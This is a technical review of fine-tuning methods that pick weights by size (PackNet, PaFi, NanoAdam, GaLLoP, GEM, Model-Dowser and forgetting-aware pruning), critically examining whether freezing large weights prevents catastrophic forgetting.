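PackNet teaches one network several tasks in turn. It freezes large weights after each task and trains the rest on the next one. This doesn't harm the old tasks, because PackNet turns off the later-trained weights whenever it runs an earlier task. Freezing the small weights instead would protect the old tasks from later training equally well. Two later methods, PaFi and NanoAdam, also choose weights by size, but they don't turn off the newly trained weights, so they lack this protection.

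### PackNet: freezing with a mask

In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) started with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They set the smallest half of the weights in every layer to zero, retrained the remaining weights on ImageNet for 10 epochs (passes through the training images) to recover lost accuracy, and then froze them permanently.

Next they trained the zeroed weights on a second task, such as telling bird species apart. The frozen weights still took part in the computation, so the network could reuse existing features for the new task. After this training, they set the smallest 75% of the newly trained weights to zero, retrained the other 25% and froze those too. They then trained the zeroed weights on a third task, and repeated the process for a fourth.

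PackNet also records which task first used each weight. To run an old task, it sets every weight that belongs to a later task to zero. In the small matrix from the start of this reference, unit B has weights of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2 and receives activations of 0.1, 1 and 5. Pruning the −0.2 leaves a sum of 0.45. If a new task trains that position to 0.3, the same input now gives 1.95. Setting the 0.3 to zero when running the old task brings the sum back to 0.45.

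The method therefore recovers the old network exactly, whichever weights it froze. Mallya and Lazebnik also tried a version that ranks whole filters by their estimated effect on the loss, rather than individual weights by size. This version also preserves the old outputs, because it cuts the connections from new filters to old ones. However, it was much worse at learning because it freed too few weights in the early layers. It misclassified 35.73% of birds, compared with 24.23% for the version that uses size.

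These error rates are for VGG-16 after it learned three extra tasks, averaged over the possible task orders. Learning without Forgetting is a rival method that trains all the weights in a way meant to keep the old outputs steady on the new images.

| Task | New classifier on frozen network | Learning without Forgetting | PackNet | Separate network per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42% | 39.23% | 29.33% | 28.42% |
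| Birds | 36.76% | 30.42% | 25.72% | 22.57% |
| Cars | 56.42% | 22.97% | 18.08% | 13.97% |
| Flowers | 20.50% | 15.21% | 10.09% | 8.65% |

PackNet's loss of 0.91 points on ImageNet came entirely from the first round of pruning, before the network was trained on birds, cars or flowers. Weight size matters at this stage because removing small weights and retraining does little damage, which is evidence for claim A. The result doesn't support claim B, because the weights trained on the new tasks would disrupt the old task if the mask didn't remove them.

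The guarantee has drawbacks. Each task leaves fewer weights to train for the next, so the error on cars was 16.00% when they were the first task added and 19.91% when they were the third. Someone also has to specify which task the network should do, and it can't do them all at once. That is a serious restriction for a language model, which has to answer whatever question comes next with a single set of weights.

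### PaFi: a fixed set of small weights

PaFi, Liao and colleagues' method, uses a mask only during training. It trains the smallest weights within each matrix and freezes the rest. The finished model uses all its weights for every task, including those it could do before this training.

Regardless of size, PaFi freezes the embeddings, which turn words into vectors, and trains every parameter in the normalisation layers. Training all the normalisation parameters casts some doubt on the idea that PaFi protects what matters most. *BERT Busters* found that RoBERTa depends heavily on a few of these parameters, and Liao and colleagues used a large version of RoBERTa.

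PaFi works well for learning new tasks by training few weights. On GLUE, a standard set of English comprehension tasks, it averaged 89.3 while training 0.5% of the weights, matching the score of ordinary fine-tuning, which trains all of them. Diff Pruning and FISH Mask, which choose weights separately for each task, averaged 87.9 and 88.0. On one task, Diff Pruning took 19.9 hours to choose which weights to train, while PaFi took two seconds. PaFi needed more trainable weights for translation from English to Romanian. With 4.5%, it scored 37.7 on the usual measure of translation quality, compared with 37.3 for ordinary fine-tuning.

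Liao and colleagues then tested whether it matters that the trained weights are small:

| Weights trained | Word meanings | Whether one sentence follows from another | Cause and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.0 | 88.1 | 96.0 |
| Smallest | 72.6 | 88.8 | 92.0 |
| Middle | 72.7 | 83.8 | 90.0 |
| Largest | 72.9 | 84.1 | 90.0 |
| Random | 71.9 | 84.5 | 91.0 |

The smallest weights have a clear advantage only in the middle column, where they beat a random choice by 4.3 points. On the other two tasks, the four choices differ about as much as repeated runs of the same method. Liao and colleagues use this comparison to answer the objection that the weights most important to the old model might also be the best ones to train. Their answer is reasonable for learning, but they didn't test whether the model kept any old ability, so PaFi provides no evidence about forgetting.

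The result is also hard to reconcile with any simple split between the roles of large and small weights. Yin and colleagues found that RoBERTa could learn three easier tasks with the smallest 90% of its weights frozen. Liao and colleagues successfully trained the larger version of RoBERTa on similar tasks with nearly all weights except the smallest frozen. The model can apparently learn such tasks through changes to either its largest or its smallest weights.

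### Do small weights do more of the learning?

If fine-tuning mostly changed small weights, freezing the large ones would barely restrict it. In *BlockLLM*, Ramesh, Laradji and colleagues (2024) examined which weights change. They trained DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, to judge film reviews, then fine-tuned it to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Most changes were tiny, and the weights that changed by more than a set threshold were mostly small ones.

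Ramesh and colleagues concluded that this contradicts the premise of magnitude pruning, and they chose weights by gradient in their own method. But the premise is that removing small weights does little harm, which could be true however much training moves them, so there is no contradiction. The count is also hard to interpret, because most weights in a network are small. If 95% of the weights are small and training moves weights regardless of their size, about 95% of the weights that move will be small too.

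Zhou and colleagues looked at gradients instead of movement. They fine-tuned BERT on the same grammar task, and a large Vision Transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they plotted each weight's gradient against its size, the points formed a shape like a hyperbola, in which only small weights had large gradients. The exception was the final classification layer, which starts from scratch in fine-tuning. When they trained the ViT from random weights, the points formed an ellipse at first and drifted towards the hyperbola as training went on.

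To measure the pattern, they defined a ratio for each weight matrix:

$$r = \frac{\text{median size of the weights with the largest gradients}}{\text{maximum size of the weights with the smallest gradients}}$$

The numerator covers the 0.01% of weights with the largest gradients and the denominator the 80% with the smallest. If the first group has a median size of 0.002 and the largest weight in the second group is 0.1, then $r$ is 0.02. A low $r$ is meant to indicate a strong link. These are the values early in fine-tuning for the attention matrices of a small and a large model:

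| Layer | ViT-Tiny | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.120 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0.070 | 0.019 |
| 11 | 0.200 | 0.019 |
| 17 | no such layer | 0.020 |
| 23 | no such layer | 0.070 |

Zhou and colleagues infer that larger models have more spare capacity and can adapt through their small weights. But $r$ divides a median by a maximum, so it would be low even if gradients were unrelated to weight size. In a matrix of a million weights that follow a bell curve, the median size is about 0.67 standard deviations and the largest of any 800,000 is nearly 5, which gives an $r$ of about 0.14. Most of the ViT-Tiny values aren't far from that. Pretrained matrices can also contain much more extreme weights, and larger matrices have more chances to contain one. A single weight of 34 standard deviations would lower $r$ to 0.02.

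Rescaling should also produce some link between large weights and small gradients, because making a weight ten times larger without changing the function divides its gradient by ten. A column of weights that happens to be scaled up will therefore have smaller gradients without holding more knowledge.

If small weights do have larger gradients, that would explain why they are good for learning, since a step of a given length lowers the loss more where the gradient is large. But it would not show that changing them is safe. A large gradient means that the output is sensitive to that weight, so if the old tasks are sensitive to the same weights as the new one, small weights are riskier to change than large ones. Elastic Weight Consolidation protects weights with large gradients on the old data for this reason. Zhou and colleagues plot gradients only on the new task, so their plots don't show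 whether the old tasks are sensitive to the same weights.

### How NanoAdam works

NanoAdam, the optimiser that Zhou and colleagues built on this observation, is Adam restricted to small weights. It first ranks the weights by size and marks a share of them, the smallest, as trainable. It updates only those weights and stores Adam's two running averages only for them. After a fixed number of steps it ranks all the weights again and makes a new mask, so a weight that has grown too large is frozen at its new value and a smaller one takes its place. The trainable share can also shrink during training, and in the GLUE experiments it fell steadily from 10% to 4%. The mask doesn't apply to the final layer or the normalisation layers.

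Because the mask moves, more weights change over the whole run than are trained at any one time. Even so, NanoAdam left more than 80% of BERT's weights unchanged when fine-tuning it on the grammar task. MicroAdam, an optimiser that picks the weights with the largest gradients at each step, eventually changed over 90%.

For a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model with 1% of the weights trainable, Zhou and colleagues calculate that NanoAdam's optimizer state takes up about 0.38 GB of memory, compared with 25.1 GB for AdamW.

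Performance on new tasks was good too. These are average scores on seven GLUE tasks:

| Optimiser | BERT-base | BERT-large | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 84.58 | 85.68 | 87.12 |
| AdamW with 8-bit storage | 85.23 | 86.77 | 87.20 |
| MicroAdam | 84.50 | 86.24 | 87.55 |
| NanoAdam | 85.65 | 87.48 | 87.92 |

NanoAdam ranks first for every model, but the margins are hard to trust. Each figure comes from a single random seed. Although the 8-bit optimiser is a less precise version of AdamW, it beat AdamW by 1.09 points on BERT-large, which suggests that chance and tuning can produce differences of about that size. Zhou and colleagues also searched learning rates up to 0.0003 for NanoAdam but only up to 0.00007 for AdamW. In the one task for which they list the best rates, AdamW's was the highest they tried, so a higher one might have done better.

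A test on LLaMA2-7B with four seeds is more convincing. After fine-tuning on school-level maths problems, the model solved 34.95% of them with NanoAdam and 33.74% with 8-bit AdamW. The spread between seeds was about half a percentage point for each. NanoAdam seems to be at least as good as ordinary fine-tuning for learning a new task.

To test whether small size was the reason, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to classify film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 task), with only 1% of the weights trainable. Accuracy was highest when they trained the smallest weights, lower with randomly chosen weights, and lowest with the largest. In a separate comparison, with the learning rate tuned for each method, training the smallest weights also worked better than training those with the largest gradients. When they repeated that comparison on images with the same learning rate for both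 methods, the final accuracies were similar, but training the small weights reached that level faster.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that large weights did badly because they adapt less readily. In their conference slides, they call such weights "knowledgeable but stubborn". They add that updating them risks overwriting what the model knows. But accuracy on SST-2 measures learning, and a model could score well or poorly on it regardless of how much else it had forgotten, so this comparison can't show which weights are safe to change.

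### What the theorem proves

Zhou and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, based on a network with two layers:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

Each neuron $i$ has incoming weights $w_i$, one outgoing weight $a_i$, and a ReLU activation $\sigma$. The product $|a_i|\,\|w_i\|$ measures the neuron's strength. The network has already learned one function, and the new task is to compute that function plus the output of one extra neuron.

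They define a fine-tuned network as "representation preserving" if its largest neurons stay fixed. Their theorem states that training only the smallest neuron whose outgoing weight has the right sign is enough to learn the new task. They prove that the old representation survives only by pointing out that the largest neurons are frozen, which satisfies the definition. They therefore assume, rather than show, that freezing these neurons preserves what the network knew.

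The rest of the theorem shows that one weak neuron can learn a new feature by itself, provided that it contributed almost nothing at first. This result does not directly cover NanoAdam, because NanoAdam selects individual weights rather than whole neurons, and a strong neuron can have tiny incoming weights even in a network with balanced layers.

A deeper problem with the set-up is that once a network has fully learned the new task, its loss on the old task doesn't depend on which weights were trained. Suppose the old network outputs 3 for some input and the extra neuron adds 1, so the right answer on the new task is 4. Any network that learns the new task perfectly will output 4, whether training changed its smallest neuron, its largest or all of them. The right answer on the old task is still 3, so all of these networks are wrong by the same amount.

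The two cases differ in whether the old answer can be recovered. If only the smallest neuron changed, deleting it restores the 3, much as PackNet's mask would, and a new output layer could also use the intact old neurons. If every neuron changed, there may be no simple way to recover the 3. Recoverability is a sensible meaning of "preserved" and the best defence of the definition, but it doesn't describe a model that has to do both tasks with the same weights.

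Zhou and colleagues ran the toy problem with 10 random seeds. Training the small weights gave an average loss of 0.0094 on the new task, compared with 0.017 for training the weights with the largest gradients. It also moved the weights about half as far. The difference between the two average losses was smaller than the variation between seeds.

### The forgetting test

The main evidence for claim B is an experiment with three image models pretrained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each model on CIFAR-10 and then on Flowers102. Afterward, they restored the saved CIFAR-10 output layer and tested the model on CIFAR-10 again. With that layer restored, any drop in accuracy comes from changes in the rest of the network.

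| Model and optimiser | CIFAR-10 before flowers | Flowers102 | CIFAR-10 after flowers | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large, AdamW | 99.30% | 92.51% | 98.61% | 0.69 |
| ViT-Large, NanoAdam | 99.37% | 98.13% | 99.35% | 0.02 |
| ResNet101, AdamW | 97.72% | 52.97% | 29.59% | 68.14 |
| ResNet101, NanoAdam | 96.32% | 81.52% | 83.77% | 12.55 |
| ResNet18, AdamW | 95.63% | 56.58% | 27.59% | 68.05 |
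| ResNet18, NanoAdam | 92.52% | 70.67% | 64.17% | 28.36 |

The striking ResNet results come from comparison with a weak baseline, because AdamW was probably badly tuned. It badly damaged performance on the old task and still classified only 53% of flowers correctly. Zhou and colleagues ran it at a constant learning rate of 0.001 for 30 epochs, and ran NanoAdam on ResNet101 at 0.01 and then 0.007. Mallya and Lazebnik reached 91.5% when they fine-tuned ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same family, on the same kinds of flower.

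They also trained only a new classifier on top of a frozen ResNet-50, which classified 81.5% of flowers correctly. NanoAdam reached the same figure with ResNet101 but lost 12.55 points on CIFAR-10, whereas a frozen network loses nothing. The comparison is rough, since the ResNet-50 had been pretrained on ImageNet but not then trained on CIFAR-10, and other settings differed as well. Still, the NanoAdam experiment doesn't include an entirely frozen network, which is an obvious baseline for a method said to prevent forgetting.

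The ResNets may also have forgotten for a reason unrelated to which weights were trained. They normalise activations using running averages, which drift towards the statistics of the new images during training unless frozen. Mallya and Lazebnik froze these averages. If Zhou and colleagues did not, the drift could account for part of the forgetting under both optimisers.

ViT-Large is the fairer test because the model trained with AdamW learned the flower task reasonably well. Zhou and colleagues had also tried three learning rates for each optimiser on CIFAR-10, and AdamW did best at the one they chose. But the difference in forgetting is only 0.67 points, from one seed, on a task where both models still score above 98%.

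NanoAdam also changed far fewer weights than AdamW, which trained them all. NanoAdam trained 0.1% of the weights at a time, apart from the layers exempt from its mask, and made a new mask every 100 steps. If the training set was the 2,040 flower images that Mallya and Lazebnik used, five epochs in batches of 128 take only 80 steps, so NanoAdam would have used the same mask throughout. A random mask of the same size might have preserved performance on CIFAR-10 just as well.

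It is also unclear what freezing the large weights preserved. NanoAdam learned CIFAR-10 by changing small weights, then learned the flowers the same way. If freezing large weights preserved performance on CIFAR-10, it must have done so either because both tasks rely on features from ImageNet or because some small weights grew enough during the first task to be frozen during the second. Testing the models on ImageNet would have shown directly whether knowledge from pretraining survived, but Zhou and colleagues tested only the two later tasks.

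Methods that forget less usually do so by learning less, but NanoAdam learned the flowers better than AdamW did in all three models. It also used higher learning rates, which would normally make forgetting worse, so its advantage can't be explained simply by a lower learning rate. Training few weights at a time isn't enough by itself to prevent forgetting. MicroAdam also updates a small fraction of the weights at each step, yet a ResNet101 trained on flowers with it scored 12.49% on CIFAR-10, close to chance.

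The last reply is weaker than it looks because the MicroAdam run failed, classifying only 14.89% of the flowers correctly. MicroAdam may also have changed most of the network by the end of the run, judging by its record on the grammar task.

Zhou and colleagues could also cite how far the weights moved. After both tasks, the ViT-Large weights had moved 0.68 from their pretrained values with NanoAdam and 0.83 with AdamW. The weights moved only 18% less with NanoAdam, yet the model forgot almost nothing, which suggests that it matters which weights change as well as how much they change in total. However, these distances include the training on CIFAR-10, which has many more images than Flowers102. They don't show how far the weights moved during the training on Flowers102, which is the movement that could have caused forgetting.

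### Forgetting in language models

All the forgetting tests in the NanoAdam paper use image models. In *NADS*, Zhang, Wu and Du (2026) report an independent test on a language model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B on Magicoder, a collection of programming exercises, and measured its coding ability and its average score on four general tests. They tuned the learning rate for every method.

*Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *NADS*, gives an idea of how much general ability the same model can lose when all its weights are fine-tuned on the same collection. The share of coding problems the model solved rose from 28.05% to 44.72%, while its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 56.64% to 48.23%. Its average over four general tests fell by only about three points, partly because its maths improved slightly. The paper's tests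 differ somewhat from those of Zhang and colleagues, so the averages aren't comparable.

These are three of the results that Zhang and colleagues report:

| Method | Average on general tests | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| NanoAdam | 40.34% | 43.31% |
| Ordinary training on a selected tenth of the data (LESS) | 40.73% | 43.01% |
| NADS | 42.52% | 44.39% |

NADS trains on the new data while keeping the model's predictions close to the original's on a set of synthetic texts, chosen because ordinary fine-tuning would change those predictions most. It retained about two points more than NanoAdam and learned slightly more. LESS trains on only the most useful tenth of the new data. It does nothing specific to protect old abilities, though training on less data is itself a gentle form of fine-tuning. It matched NanoAdam on both retention and learning, so in this test freezing the large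 weights preserved no more than training on fewer examples.

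## Does size work better when combined with gradients or activations?

NanoAdam chooses weights by size alone. Other recent methods combine size with the gradient on the new task, the activation that a weight multiplies, or the change that training has already made to the weight. They differ in which weights they treat as safe to change, and even in whether they assume that changing a small weight does less harm than changing a large one.

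### Three weights, five rankings

Suppose a layer has three weights, P, Q and R. Output sensitivity here means how far the network's output moves when the receiving unit's summed input rises by one.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Gradient on the new task | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Activation it multiplies | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output sensitivity | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Five rules for choosing which weights to train first give five different orders:

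| Train first the weights with the | P | Q | R | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallest size | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | P, Q, R |
| largest gradient | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.16 | R, P, Q |
| largest gradient ÷ size | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | P, R, Q |
| smallest sensitivity × size × activation | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.8 | Q, P, R |
| smallest sensitivity × activation | 6 | 1.5 | 1 | R, Q, P |

The last rule does not use weight size. It follows from the formula for how much a small change to a weight affects the output, and it would train the largest weight first.

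### Dividing the gradient by the size

Choudhary, Sulaıman and colleagues (2025), in *GaLLoP*, train the weights with the highest

$$s_i = \frac{|g_i|}{|\theta_i| + \varepsilon}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient on the new task, $\theta_i$ is the pretrained weight and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They compute the gradients once, on half of the training examples, and keep the resulting mask throughout. Their reasoning is that a large gradient marks a weight as useful for the new task, while a small size means that changing it disturbs little old knowledge.

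Kang, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025) use the same ratio in *GEM*, but for nearly the opposite reason. They argue that a change matters in proportion to the weight's original value, so training alters the model's behaviour most through small weights with large gradients. If that were right, GaLLoP would pick the weights whose changes disturb the model most.

Theory doesn't clearly support either view, because the effect of a small change doesn't depend on the weight's size. Kang and colleagues offer a derivation that starts from the fact that a step of gradient descent lowers the loss by about the learning rate times the squared gradient. Size enters only when they divide both sides by the size of the weights. In the example, a gradient step on R lowers the loss 16 times as much as one on P, although P's ratio is twice as large.

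They also call the ratio of gradient to weight scale-invariant, but rescaling changes it more than it changes size. If a ReLU unit's incoming weights are made ten times larger without changing the network's function, their gradients shrink tenfold and their ratios shrink a hundredfold. The product of weight and gradient, which Datta and colleagues use, would stay the same.

GEM adds a second idea, which is to train more weights in some layers than in others. It turns the ratios in a layer into shares that add up to one, and calculates their entropy $\mathcal{H}$, which is highest when the shares are equal. Each layer's budget is then proportional to

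$$\alpha = \|\rho\| \cdot \mathcal{H}$$

where $\|\rho\|$ is the norm of the layer's ratios. A layer with four ratios of 1 has an $\alpha$ of about 2.8. A layer with ratios of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has the same total but an $\alpha$ of only 1.3, so it gets less than half the budget.

Kang and colleagues measured only how well models learned the new task, so their results say nothing about forgetting. But they did compare the ratio with the gradient alone and with a random choice, training 0.1% of the weights each time. These are the scores on film reviews (SST-2) and reading comprehension (SQuAD) for three small language models:

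| Model and task | Random | Largest gradient | Largest ratio, equal layer budgets | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, reviews | 89.33 | 88.07 | 85.34 | 89.53 |
| OPT-125M, reading | 61.69 | 61.03 | 59.52 | 62.98 |
| OPT-1.3B, reviews | 93.15 | 91.74 | 91.98 | 93.84 |
| OPT-1.3B, reading | 81.22 | 79.83 | 80.48 | 82.23 |
| Phi-2, reviews | 94.09 | 94.32 | 93.37 | 94.44 |
| Phi-2, reading | 90.57 | 89.92 | 88.70 | 90.89 |

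The first three methods all train the same number of weights in every layer. Under this constraint, the ratio did worse than random selection in all six cases and beat the gradient alone only on OPT-1.3B. On two more tasks with that model, the ratio beat the gradient by more than five points but still did worse than random selection.

GEM beats random selection in every row, so its advantage seems to come from how it divides the budget between layers. Weight size plays some part in that division, because the budgets depend on the ratios. Kang and colleagues didn't test whether the ranking of individual weights also helps, which would require comparing GEM with random selection within the same layer budgets.

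### Learning the format of the answers

Choudhary and colleagues do test for forgetting. Before developing GaLLoP, they ran a pilot on Gemma 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, using eight multiple-choice tests of commonsense and science. They fine-tuned the model on one test at a time, training either its largest or its smallest weights, then measured its accuracy on all eight.

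Training the largest weights gave only 3 to 4% accuracy, both on the test used for training and on the other seven. Training the smallest gave about 50 to 70% on the test used for training and 30 to 40% on the others. The researchers conclude that training small weights enhances the model's pretrained knowledge.

However, the untuned model also scored 3 to 4%, far below the 35% or so that guessing would average across the eight tests (three have two options per question, one has three and four have four). Gemma scored so low because it usually didn't name an option. For example, when asked to choose between two ways of raising and lowering a camera on a kite, it wrote out both.

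So the 30 to 40% on untrained tests is about what a model would score by guessing, once it had learned to name an option. The pilot shows that the model can learn the answer format by changing its small weights. It can't show that the model kept its earlier abilities, because the untuned model showed almost none on the test that fine-tuning could have destroyed.

The result for the largest weights is also suspicious. The model scored 4% on the test it trained on, so it learned almost nothing, whereas Liao and colleagues found that RoBERTa could learn new tasks about as well through its largest weights as through a random set. The training run may have failed, perhaps because rounding in the bfloat16 number format erased small changes to large weights.

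The main experiments trained between 0.24% and 2.86% of the weights in Gemma 2B and LLaMA3 8B. On LLaMA3 8B, GaLLoP had the best average results on both the training tasks and other tasks at every share tested. On Gemma 2B, LoRA and DoRA did better than GaLLoP at the two lowest shares. Full fine-tuning worked well on Gemma 2B but failed on LLaMA3 8B even on the training tasks, so it is a weak baseline for the larger model.

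Choudhary and colleagues measure forgetting as the relative drop in accuracy on the untrained tests, counting any gain as zero. GaLLoP's forgetting score was zero for both models. This means little for Gemma, whose accuracy could hardly fall. Even for LLaMA3 8B, a better grasp of the answer format could hide a loss of knowledge. Suppose a model names an option on only half the questions and is right on 80% of those, so its overall accuracy is 40%. If, after fine-tuning, it always names an option but is right only half the time, its accuracy rises to 50% and the measure shows no forgetting.

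The BoolQ results show how much answer format matters. After training on this set of true-or-false questions, the GaLLoP models increasingly answered other tests in the wrong format, for instance by writing an explanation. They mostly scored lower on those tests than models trained with SAFT, an earlier method that picks weights by gradient alone.

Comparing SAFT with GaLLoP also shows what size adds, because Choudhary and colleagues ran both methods with the same settings and changed only the score. GaLLoP did roughly 10% better on average, both on tests the model was fine-tuned for and on others, though the gap narrowed at the highest share of trainable weights. Dividing by size therefore helped accuracy here, but it's less clear that it reduced forgetting. In 20 runs on LLaMA3 8B, fine-tuned on a test of physical commonsense with 1.85% of the weights trainable, neither method showed any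 forgetting on this measure. SAFT did show forgetting in other runs, for example when it trained 0.47% of the weights on WinoGrande, the largest dataset.

On Gemma, Choudhary and colleagues also tested size alone. It generally did better than the gradient alone but worse than the ratio, though it came close to the ratio when more weights were trainable. They didn't test a random mask, which is a serious gap because the same ratio did worse than random selection in Kang and colleagues' tests.

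### Adding activations and output sensitivity

Model-Dowser, the method that Hwang and colleagues propose, doesn't look at the new task when it chooses weights. It freezes those that seem to matter most to the pretrained model's outputs. Its score adapts the sensitivity formula from the start of this reference, which multiplies the output's sensitivity to the receiving unit ($J_i$), the change in the weight ($\Delta W_{ij}$) and the incoming activation ($h_j$). Nobody knows $\Delta W_{ij}$ before training, so Hwang and colleagues substitute the weight's current size:

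$$S_{ij} = \|J_i\| \cdot |W_{ij}| \cdot |h_j|$$

Model-Dowser ranks the weights in each layer by a score $S_{ij}$, which is similar to Wanda's pruning score multiplied by the output sensitivity. It then trains the lowest-scoring share and freezes the rest.

Measuring $J_i$ and $h_j$ requires input, but the pretraining data are rarely available, so Hwang and colleagues feed the model random tokens and let it continue them, producing 64 pieces of text to measure on. The resulting ranking agreed closely with one based on real data (rank correlation 0.89).

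Calculating $J_i$ exactly would take a separate backward pass for every output, so they estimate it by giving each output a random plus or minus sign, adding up the signed outputs, and calculating the gradient of the total. If a unit affects two outputs with strengths of 3 and 4, the true norm is 5. The gradient is 7 or 1 in size, depending on the signs, and the average of the squares is 25, or $5^2$. In practice they average the sizes instead of the squares, because very small squares can round to zero. That gives 4 in this example, and they prove that the result is always between about 71% and 100% of the true norm. They use eight sets of signs for each text.

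They tested the method on two models that answer questions about images, NVILA-Lite 2B and LLaVA-1.5 7B. One of the new tasks was ImageNet-R, in which the model identifies what a painting, cartoon or sketch shows. They trained the last 20 layers of each language model and measured what each model retained by its average accuracy on six older tests.

The closest competitor was SPIDER, from *Learn from Downstream and Be Yourself in Multimodal Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025), which also uses weight size. Hwang and colleagues say it tracks each weight's size and accumulated gradients during training, uses them to rank the weights by importance, and updates only a subset. Storing this history takes about three times the memory of ordinary fine-tuning.

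| Model and method | Average on old tests | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| NVILA, untuned | 62.3% | 22.2% |
| NVILA, full fine-tuning | 21.7% | 92.3% |
| NVILA, SPIDER | 45.1% | 91.9% |
| NVILA, Model-Dowser | 58.8% | 90.3% |
| LLaVA, untuned | 61.0% | 16.3% |
| LLaVA, full fine-tuning | 29.2% | 89.7% |
| LLaVA, SPIDER | 48.4% | 89.3% |
| LLaVA, Model-Dowser | 57.4% | 88.8% |

Model-Dowser kept most of the old ability and scored one or two points lower on the new task. Results were more mixed when the new task was captioning photographs. LLaVA kept about 59% on the old tests with either method, although Model-Dowser's captions were better. Hwang and colleagues also trained LLaVA on five specialised subjects in turn, from medicine to finance. By the end, accuracy on the first four had fallen by an average of 2.5 points with Model-Dowser, compared with 15.6 with full fine-tuning.

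The comparison with SPIDER is uneven because SPIDER trained 50% of the weights and Model-Dowser only 10%. When Model-Dowser trained half the weights in all 28 of NVILA's layers, its average on the old tests was 47.5%, not far above SPIDER's 45.1%. Training more layers also adds to forgetting, so Model-Dowser might still have a clear lead if both methods trained the same share of weights in the same number of layers. But much of the gap in the table probably comes from the difference in how many weights each method trained. With 10% of the weights trainable in all layers, random masks came within about two points of Model-Dowser.

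### Is a weight's size a fair stand-in for its future change?

Replacing $\Delta W_{ij}$ with $|W_{ij}|$ means assuming that training will change each weight in proportion to its size. There is little reason to expect this, because plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient on the new task, and AdamW takes steps of similar length for every weight.

Hwang and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples for five passes in batches of 128, or about 390 steps. With a learning rate of 0.00002, AdamW would move a weight by about 0.008 if every step went in the same direction. That is 1% of a weight of 0.8, but eight times a weight of 0.001. Substituting a weight's size for its change therefore greatly overstates the likely change to large weights and can understate the change to tiny ones. Hwang and colleagues describe the substitution as a conservative approximation meant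 for ranking weights rather than predicting the exact shift, but it isn't conservative for weights that move further than their own size.

In the three-weight example, suppose we train two of the weights and each changes by 0.005. Model-Dowser freezes R and trains P and Q, which could shift the output by up to 0.0375. If the score left out size, we would freeze P instead, and the output could shift by at most 0.0125.

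One argument for including size is that it keeps the Model-Dowser score the same when a ReLU unit is rescaled. The changes in size, activation and sensitivity cancel out, while sensitivity times activation alone would change. But a fixed change to a weight has a different effect after rescaling, so a score meant to predict that effect should change too.

Hwang and colleagues didn't repeat their experiments with size left out of the score, which would have settled the matter. They also didn't try freezing the largest weights by size alone. Because the score is a product, a weight close to zero can score low whatever its other two factors are, so many of the weights that Model-Dowser trains may simply be small. Its results therefore can't show whether size helps, hurts or accounts for most of the method's benefit.

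### Undoing changes after training

Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, let every weight train and then reset most of them to their pretrained values. For each weight they calculate

$$S = |\Delta W| - \overline{|W|}\,\frac{|\Delta W|}{|W|}$$

where $W$ is the pretrained weight, $\Delta W$ is the change that fine-tuning made, and $\overline{|W|}$ is the average size of the weights in the same matrix. They keep the 10% of changes with the highest scores and undo the rest. The first term favours large changes, which the new task presumably needs. The second penalises changes that are large relative to the original weight, which they believe cause forgetting.

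To justify the penalty, they rewrite the fine-tuned weight as the pretrained weight times $1 + \Delta W/W$ and argue that only the ratio $\Delta W/W$ can cause forgetting. But this rewriting is just algebra and doesn't show that a relative change does more harm than an absolute one.

The score also equals $|\Delta W|\,(1 - \overline{|W|}/|W|)$, which is positive only if the weight is larger than average. Suppose training has changed P, Q and R by 0.01 each. Their average size is 0.4, so their scores are −0.03, about −0.003 and 0.005, and the method keeps the change to R first. In a matrix whose weights follow a bell curve, about 42% are larger than average, so keeping only the changes with the top 10% of scores undoes every change to a smaller-than-average weight. In the finished model, only some of the large weights have changed, which is the reverse of what claim B recommends.

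Huang and colleagues' method caused almost no forgetting when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on eight tasks separately. After each task, they tested the model on general knowledge in English and Chinese, mathematics and coding. The untuned model averaged 61.3% on these general tests, and the model tuned with their method averaged about 61.2%. Its accuracy on the new tasks was almost the same as after full fine-tuning, which often reduced the general scores to chance or zero. For instance, after full fine-tuning on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model solved none of the coding problems. This seems to be at least partly because the model was stuck in the answer format of its new task, which might be easier to reverse than a real loss of knowledge.

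Huang and colleagues tested pruning without the pretrained size, keeping the 10% of changes that were largest in absolute terms. Their tables give conflicting results. In one, the average on general tests is only about 42%, which would make the pretrained size very important. For the model trained on WikiQA, a set of factual questions, that table gives a general average of 12.9%, while a second table gives 62.1%. For WinoGrande, the first gives 57.7% and the second 61.8%, and the lower figure matches what the second table reports for undoing only half of the changes. If the higher figures are right, including the pretrained size added less than one point on either task.

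They also ranked changes by their size times the incoming activation, as Wanda does for weights. This kept the general average at about 60%, but accuracy on the new tasks was 78%, compared with 82% after full fine-tuning.

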